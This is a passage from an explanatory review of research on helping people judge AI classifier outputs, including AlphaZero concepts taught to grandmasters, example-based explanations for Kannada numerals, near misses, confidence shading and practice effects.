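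Abarca and colleagues write that the explanations improved people's confidence and their sense that they could predict the system. The study cannot show an improvement, because everyone saw explanations. Participants also did not have to tell a sound model from a faulty one, so the experts' criticisms might reflect real gaps in the explanations or just higher standards.

### Grandmasters and moves they would not have played

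Even the best human experts can find a model's output unfamiliar. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players did not have, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

AlphaZero represents each chess position internally as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept, such as a type of plan, corresponds to a pattern in those numbers. They searched for patterns that used as few of the numbers as possible, then kept only those that contained something found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. They also required that teaching the concept to another AI program that did not already know it helped that program. For each remaining concept, they picked positions that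 illustrated it well and used them as puzzles.

Three of the grandmasters had ratings between 2700 and 2800, and the fourth between 2600 and 2700. Each first looked for the best move in four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the continuation it had calculated. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of puzzles.

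| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's moves | Afterwards, on new puzzles | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 puzzles |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 puzzles |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 puzzles |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 puzzle |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The average gain was 22 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 46 because there were only four players and their gains varied widely.

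The study also had no comparison group that tried the later puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's moves. Schut and colleagues accept that those puzzles might have been easier. The players may also have learned simply that the expected answer was often an odd-looking move. But the scores may understate what they learned, because in the last round the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

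The grandmasters' comments are better evidence that they understood the ideas. In one position, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn advance that left its own king looking exposed. The grandmaster had chosen a different plan but, after seeing AlphaZero's, described the queen move as useful, explained what it prevented, and called the pawn advance "not natural". This player first solved none of the four puzzles on that concept, and later solved two of four new ones. But learning did not always work. On another concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but missed it in a later one.

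Schut and colleagues think that human players learn to expect certain ideas in certain positions, while AlphaZero has no such habits. This fits Chase and Simon's suggestion that a familiar pattern brings to mind the moves that usually go with it. This recall normally helps a master, but it could get in the way when the best move is unusual.

The grandmasters were still in a much better position than someone judging Kannada numerals. They could play through AlphaZero's continuation and see why the move was good, even when they had not thought of it. Subject knowledge can therefore help people check an answer they could not have found, as long as they see enough of the reasoning behind it.

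### How much the evidence on expertise can bear

Interviews are a good way to find out how people go wrong. Naqvi and colleagues would probably not have learned that some data scientists blame the explanation tool for faults in the data without listening to them think aloud. But 12 experts are too few to show how common this is, and interviews cannot show that experience leads people to do it. People who stay in data science long enough to become experts may have been more sceptical to begin with.

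Many studies also measure expertise poorly. Ziadeh and Knoche write that most rely only on people's ratings of their own knowledge. Naqvi and colleagues tried a standard self-rating scale and dropped it because almost everyone rated themselves highly.

An objective test did not solve the problem. When Naqvi and colleagues advertised their study on public forums, they received 400 responses with high scores on a test of AI knowledge. In the interviews, most of these people knew much less than their scores implied and were using generative AI during the study. The researchers discarded that round and recruited again through newsletters, professional groups and people they trusted. Online studies that use a test or self-rating without an interview could easily miss the same problem.

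Few studies test a system with the people it is meant for. Of the 41 papers in Ziadeh and Knoche's survey, only 12 tested with the intended domain experts. The rest used data analysts or crowd workers, who are paid to do short online tasks.

Ziadeh and Knoche think this helps explain why researchers disagree about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice over one's own judgement. They count nine studies that found it and four that did not. Much of the evidence for it came from crowd workers doing tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend, and some came from experts doing tasks outside their jobs. Studies of experts doing realistic work in their own field found weaker signs of automation bias or none. But in the thesis *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, Simkute writes that experts often either rely on AI too much or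 refuse to use it.

Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that crowd workers follow wrong advice largely because they have no reason to check it. That is plausible, but crowd workers usually also know less about the subject, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of motivation from that of knowledge. Similarly, Nourani and colleagues' novices may have trusted the classifier because they could not recognise the insects, or because they did not care enough to look closely.

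## Ways of showing outputs to non-experts and what to ask them

People who cannot read Kannada don't know how much a numeral can vary before it becomes a different one. A display can supply some of that knowledge by showing typical examples of a class, or examples of other classes people might confuse it with. Designers can also explain the subject, let people practise beforehand, or ask a question that takes less knowledge to answer.

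Explanations do not reliably help people judge a model's outputs. Most experiments have tested displays that show which input features mattered to the model, and Cau (2025) says the evidence that these displays improve accuracy or reduce overreliance is inconclusive. The table sorts the main alternatives by what they supply. "Tested" means that researchers tried the idea on people with little experience of the material, and "inferred" means that it follows from experiments on perception or learning that did not involve checking a classifier.

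| Recommendation | What it gives a non-expert | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Show typical members of the predicted class | What the class usually looks like | Tested with non-experts |
| Add unusual members of the same class | How much the class can vary | Inferred from perception research |
| Show the classes people might confuse it with | Where the class ends | Tested with non-experts |
| Shade an image by the classifier's confidence | Where to look | Tested with non-experts |
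| Add facts about the subject | Reasons to accept or doubt an output | Tested with non-experts, mixed results |
| Relate a new task to a familiar one | A link to what they already know | Tested for understanding a model, untested for catching its errors |
| Ask which reference image matches best | A question that needs no class names | Tested with non-experts, untested for checking a classifier |
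| Let people refer items to an expert | Something to do when in doubt | Untested against a display without this option |
| Give practice with feedback first | Experience of the class and its limits | Inferred from perception research |

### Showing typical members of the class

The original twin system often explains a misread numeral with odd-looking members of the wrong class, which make the mistake look reasonable. Ford and Keane's 2025 method, Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection (FGNS), shows typical members of the predicted class instead. It leaves the classifier as it is and works in six steps:

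1. **Find the important parts of each training image.** LIME divides an image into small patches, alters different combinations of them 500 times, and records how the classifier's answer changes. FGNS keeps the patches with the most influence.
2. **Find the patches that recur.** FGNS compares 1,000 images of each digit and keeps patches that turn up often or in much the same place.
3. **Check that they matter across the class.** A second tool, SAGE, blanks out each patch in many images and measures how far the classifier's confidence changes. FGNS drops patches that make little difference.
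4. **Remove near-duplicates.** FGNS sorts the remaining patches into seven groups by shape and keeps the highest-scoring one in each, unless it largely overlaps another. Each survivor becomes a mask, which works like a stencil that exposes one part of the image.
5. **Build a class prototype.** Each pixel of the prototype is the median of that pixel across all the training images of the digit.
6. **Rank the training images.** FGNS scores each image by how much it differs from the prototype inside the masks, and shows the three with the lowest scores.

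The score in the last step is

L = ρ × Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖²

where N is a training image, P is the prototype and Mᵢ is one of the masks. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, so everything outside the mask becomes zero. The double bars with the square mean adding up the squared differences that remain. Ford and Keane set ρ, an overall weight, to 1.

Suppose an image has only four pixels, each with a darkness from 0 to 1. One mask covers pixels 1 and 2, another covers pixel 3, and none covers pixel 4. The table shows the prototype of the class that the classifier assigned to the new image, and A and B are two training images from that class. For simplicity, the "distance" column compares raw pixels, whereas the real twin system compares feature contributions.

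| Image | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Squared distance from new image | FGNS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New image | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | | |
| Prototype | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | | |
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.33 |

A nearest-neighbour search picks B, an untypical member of the class that looks like the new image. FGNS picks A, which matches the prototype on the pixels the masks cover. A's dark fourth pixel doesn't count against it, because no mask covers that pixel. Someone who sees the new image beside A is more likely to notice that the new image doesn't belong to the class.

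The FGNS formula does not include the new image. If FGNS ranks every training image in a class, every image the classifier labels *mūru* will come with the same three examples. But Ford and Keane also say that the twin system first retrieves candidates that resemble the new image, which would make the examples vary. If the choice of examples hardly depends on the new image, a printed sheet with three good examples of each digit might work as well, though nobody has tested that.

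Ford and Keane checked the method on 100 images, half of them misclassified. Its examples were closer to the prototype than the original neighbours were (an average distance of 4.14 against 5.55) and further from the new image (6.87 against 4.92). This confirms that the program follows its formula. They tested separately whether it helps people, in their 98-person trial with 36 Kannada numerals. The classifier often confused the six digits used in the test.

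| Measure | Original neighbours | FGNS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of wrong labels (1–5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rating of right labels (1–5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Correct judgements | 65% | 70% |
| Incorrect judgements | 21% | 17% |
| Time per item | 15.7 s | 12.9 s |

People who saw typical examples made about two more correct judgements out of 36 and were faster. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 9.6 percentage points, so the benefit could be tiny or fairly large. The two groups rated correct labels almost the same, so most of the gain probably came from incorrect labels. In that case, the group that saw typical examples caught roughly 10 percentage points more of the errors.

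### When a correct output looks unusual

Typical examples could also lead people to reject correct labels. Ford and Keane show a sloppy *nālku*, the Kannada 4, that lacks the usual gap between its top curve and its final stroke. If the classifier labels it correctly, FGNS will put it beside three neat examples that all have the gap. Someone who reads Kannada would presumably ignore the difference, but a newcomer may think the missing gap proves the label wrong.

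The average rating of correct labels did not fall noticeably in the trial, but this is reassuring only about ordinary items. If 2 of the 18 correctly labelled numerals were unusual, and typical examples lowered the ratings of those two by a full point, the average for correct labels would drop by only 0.11, which is within the trial's margin of error of about 0.17. Ford and Keane did not analyse unusual items separately.

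This matters more in normal use than in the trial, because correct outputs are far more common in normal use. If 4 of 100 outputs contain errors, raising the detection rate by 10 percentage points catches 0.4 more errors. If the same examples also led people to reject 2 more of the 96 correct outputs, they would raise five extra false alarms for each extra error they caught.

Researchers could test this by choosing correctly labelled numerals that lie far from the prototype and showing them with typical examples, close neighbours, or both. I expect showing both to work best for these numerals, because people learned more from varied examples in most of the training studies, but this is an inference.

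### Showing where the class ends

Examples from the predicted class are often enough to reveal an error when the correct class looks very different. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, a 2021 study of image classifiers, reports that people caught easy errors when they saw three nearest neighbours. A chameleon looks nothing like a stick insect, so the examples made the mistake obvious. The same display failed when the classes looked alike, as with Cardigan and Pembroke corgis, or palaces and monasteries. Kannada numerals are probably closer to the corgi case for someone who has never learned them.

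When classes look alike, showing people examples from the predicted class can mislead them. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier experiment on bird species in which people shown such examples accepted 81.5% of the wrong labels. A bird that the classifier wrongly calls a Caspian tern usually looks a lot like the Caspian terns in the training set.

One remedy is to show a near miss, an example that closely resembles the item but belongs to another class. *Explaining with Attribute-based and Relational Near Misses* (2023), which deals with telling facial expressions of pain from those of disgust, distinguishes two ways to get a near miss. A program can make the smallest change to the item that moves it into another class, or it can search for the most similar real example from that class.

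Nguyen and colleagues' display shows the nearest training image from each of the classifier's most likely classes. They tested it on 60 lay people, who had to accept or reject the classifier's label for a bird. People were right 54.55% of the time when they saw five examples from the predicted class, and 64.58% of the time when they saw one example from each of the top five classes. Both displays had five pictures, so the gain must have come from which pictures people saw.

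They were still wrong on more than a third of the birds. One picture per class shows the alternatives but not how much each class can vary. People also can't find the right species in the display if it isn't one of the five. A fuller version might show two or three varied examples of the predicted class beside one or two examples from similar classes. Nobody seems to have compared this with either simpler display.

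The evidence is somewhat divided on whether to show non-experts near misses or typical examples. Ford and Keane cite research showing that examples near a class boundary are often more informative than the closest ones, yet their method moves towards the centre of the class. They also cite a study in which people explained misclassified images by editing them, and often changed more than the minimum, making the images more typical of a class. This suggests that the smallest possible change, although mathematically neat, may not be the clearest example for a person.

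### Shading an image by confidence

People who search a large image can miss something because they never look at it, and seeing more examples won't fix that. Many medical systems draw a box or circle around anything suspicious. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016) says these marks help people judge what is inside but can make them overlook what is outside. In one experiment it describes, marking the wrong place led to twice as many misses as marking nothing.

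Kneusel and Mozer tried shading instead. They tinted the image red, more strongly where the classifier was more confident that a target was present. In three of their seven experiments, people searched satellite photographs for a McDonald's restaurant, a task few of them had probably practised much. The table covers two of these experiments, each with 90 people. In the first, a buzzer sounded when people clicked on the wrong place, and they could try again. In the second, they could answer only once per photograph.

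| Measure | No highlighting | Boxes | Graded shading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants found, with further tries | 43.9% | 62.8% | 70.7% |
| Time to give up when there was none | 9.4 s | 9.6 s | 11.3 s |
| Restaurants found, one answer | 18% | 29% | 34% |
| Average d′, one answer | 2.07 | 2.45 | 2.60 |

Both kinds of highlighting helped a great deal, although they also led people to see more restaurants that weren't there. The advantage of shading over boxes is less certain, because it was clear when people could try again but the difference in d′ was only marginally significant (p = .057). Kneusel and Mozer calculated d′ as if each photograph contained 100 separate places to judge, so these values can't be compared with those for numerals or fingerprints.

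Shading helped even when the classifier's confidence in the restaurant's location was below 50%, too low for the boxes to mark it. People with shading also did better than the classifier alone, which had a d′ between 2.1 and 2.2. The classifier processed small patches of roof and car park, while people could use the wider scene, including main roads, where these restaurants tend to be.

Some of the benefit of highlighting may have little to do with the classifier. Li, Wolfe and Hulleman report in *Errors in Visual Search* that people make fewer errors in a noisy display when every item position is highlighted, whether or not it holds a target. But random shading seemed to make searching for a digit slightly harder in Kneusel and Mozer's fourth experiment, perhaps because it left some of the targets faint.

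Shading suits satellite images and scans better than single numerals. Someone judging one Kannada numeral already knows where to look, and red shading won't help them decide whether it is a *mūru*.

### Adding facts and relating one task to another

Written notes can give people knowledge they would otherwise have to work out from pictures. For Arabic numerals, people could read that a 2 can have a loop but a 6 needs a tail. Nobody has tested notes like these on Kannada numerals, but there is some evidence from finance.

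In *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI* (2022), Dikmen and Burns had non-experts invest in loans with the help of an AI assistant. Some also received information that expert decision-makers had identified as useful. These participants trusted the assistant less and relied on it less when it was wrong, but their overall investment results did not improve.

Dikmen's thesis, *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, appears to describe the same experiment, with 60 people, but reports better task performance. The thesis may use a different measure. With about 20 people in each of three conditions, the result could also depend on the choice of analysis. Both accounts report less reliance on wrong advice, so that finding is safer. This drop would not raise overall performance if people also ignored more of the good advice.

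A different approach is to build on an explanation that people already understand. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, worked with models that predict a number, such as a person's risk of diabetes. The explanation gives each factor a weight, and multiplying the weights by the person's values and adding up the results approximates the model's prediction. When people move on to heart disease, the display shows how each weight changes:

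new weight = scale × old weight

In one example, body mass index has a similar influence on both risks, while age matters 1.6 times as much for heart disease. Average blood sugar has an effect 5.1 times smaller and in the opposite direction. The method keeps as many scales as possible at 1, so people have fewer changes to remember.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 400 people, using health risks and air pollution. People who saw the scales estimated the explanation's output for the second task better than those who saw no explanation or a separate one. They also remembered the weights better. In smaller think-aloud sessions, people without an explanation for the second task tended to reuse the old weights unchanged. Some preferred separate explanations because they were simpler.

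The experiment measured whether people understood the model, but a person can understand a model perfectly without knowing when it is wrong. It also used tables of numbers, and the median participant took 71 minutes. A visual version might show which strokes a Kannada numeral shares with a familiar digit and which stroke distinguishes it. That could help people notice a difference they would otherwise miss, or it could lead them to treat a superficial resemblance as meaningful.

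### Choosing the question

To answer "Is this label correct?", people have to decide how much difference is too much. Asking whether two images belong to the same class means they don't need the class names, which newcomers may have trouble remembering. They still have to allow for variation within a class, because two handwritten versions of the digit *mūru* can differ more from each other than a *mūru* differs from another digit.

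Non-experts can answer "Which of these examples does this output match best?" just by comparing. Roads and Mozer, in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Classification Via Cognitive Theories of Similarity* (2017), had people choose the reference image most similar to a new one, and used the class of the chosen reference as the answer. People could classify rectangles and faces this way without knowing what the classes were. The references have to be well chosen, because a poor set can make the wrong class look like the best match.

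Signal detection theory suggests why a comparison may be easier. Someone with a d′ of 1.1, as in the 2022 Kannada study, would get about 71% of yes/no judgements right if they favoured neither answer. If they could compare the right class with one wrong class and pick the better match, the same formula predicts

share correct = Φ(d′ / √2) = Φ(0.78) ≈ 78%

where Φ gives the share of the standard bell curve below a point. The person gains because they have two impressions to compare, and they can't simply accept everything. This assumes that the right class is one of the two and that they can judge both equally well. With more choices, the share correct would fall.

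A program can make the same kind of comparison before people do. Nguyen and colleagues trained a second model to judge whether two images show the same class, then multiplied its score by the classifier's confidence. In an invented example, the classifier gives Caspian tern 0.5 and elegant tern 0.4, and the second model gives their nearest examples 0.3 and 0.9. The products are 0.15 and 0.36, so the label changes to elegant tern. This method raised the accuracy of ten bird, car and dog classifiers by 0.5 to 11.8 percentage points. People would then have fewer errors to find, though the remaining ones might be harder to spot.

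Researchers sometimes also ask people to predict the classifier's answer. In *Won't you see my neighbor?* (2022), participants first judged whether a picture was about baseball, then predicted the classifier's answer and rated their confidence. Separating the two answers is useful because someone may correctly predict that a classifier will make a mistake. A designer who only wants to catch errors needs the person's own judgement, preferably collected before that person sees the label.

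Asking people how sure they are helps only if their confidence tracks their accuracy. In *Developing an explainable artificial intelligence tool for training novices*, Barigye had 219 people sort skin lesions into melanomas and harmless moles. Their confidence rose although their accuracy remained low. Fingerprint examiners, by contrast, were more accurate than students on an unfamiliar task but less confident. Designers should therefore check confidence against correct answers before using it to decide which outputs need a second look.

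People also need a way to refer items they can't judge. A "refer to an expert" button would turn neutral ratings, which presumably made up about 13% of judgements with FGNS, into useful referrals. How useful depends on whether people are unsure more often about errors than about correct labels, which Ford and Keane do not report. The translation study by Ki and colleagues offered such an option but did not compare results with and without it.

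*Knowing (Not) to Know* offers some indirect support. Domain experts who saw an explanation of an AI's overall logic became better at judging their own ability, and then handed tasks to the AI more often and with better results. This happened mainly when the explanation showed that the AI reasoned differently from them. Experts who hand work to a machine are in a very different position from lay people who refer a machine's output to an expert, so the result may not apply to lay people.

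### Practice before the first real item

Practice with feedback should help people learn what a class looks like, but a few examples may not be enough. In each of two rounds of Barigye's experiment, people trained on six lesions and then took a test on 14 more. They saw typical examples, similar lesions, highlighted areas, explanations from ChatGPT or no explanation. Their average accuracy was 56.5%, which Barigye's poster describes as fewer than three more correct answers out of 40 than they would get by guessing.

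The five groups did not differ significantly. With about 44 people in each, a comparison between any two would miss a difference of 0.4 standard deviations about half the time, so one kind of explanation may still be somewhat better than another. No kind of explanation gave people a working knowledge of melanoma from 12 training lesions. The students who learned to sense abnormal skin tissue at a glance had needed about 315 images.

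*Image Training, Using Random Images of Melanoma* compared two ways of training novices, with pictures and with the ABC rules, a checklist of warning signs. Both made novices somewhat better at recognising harmless lesions, but neither increased the share of melanomas they caught. People checking a classifier's outputs need to get better at catching mistakes at least as much as at recognising correct outputs.

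A sensible course on Kannada numerals would use many handwritten versions of each digit, include the pairs that people confuse, and show the right answer after each attempt. It could then use real outputs from the classifier, with enough errors for people to learn what the errors look like. The learning studies support the first part, but the second is untested, and people who had practised on many errors might expect too many in normal use.

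### Why helpfulness and trust are poor guides

Non-experts who miss an error can't know that an explanation has misled them. This may be why people in the 2022 Kannada study found explanations fairly helpful even for errors they mostly missed.

The opposite can also happen. In the FGNS trial, typical examples improved people's judgements without making the explanations seem significantly more helpful (p = .521). Both groups rated explanations of right labels above 4 out of 5 and explanations of wrong labels just over 3. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with health risks, people who saw the scales understood the second model better, but the groups did not differ significantly in how helpful they found the explanations.

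Trust did not change significantly in the FGNS trial either (p = .153). Ford and Keane call this a gap between explanation quality and perceived trust, though they say it may protect people from overtrust. There was little reason for trust to rise, because both groups were judging the same classifier, half of its labels in the test were wrong, and better examples only made the errors easier to see.

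Designers who choose the display people trust most might well choose the wrong one. In the lending experiment, the people who trusted the assistant less also followed less of its bad advice. To test a display, designers need items with known answers, and they need to count separately the errors people catch and the correct outputs they reject.
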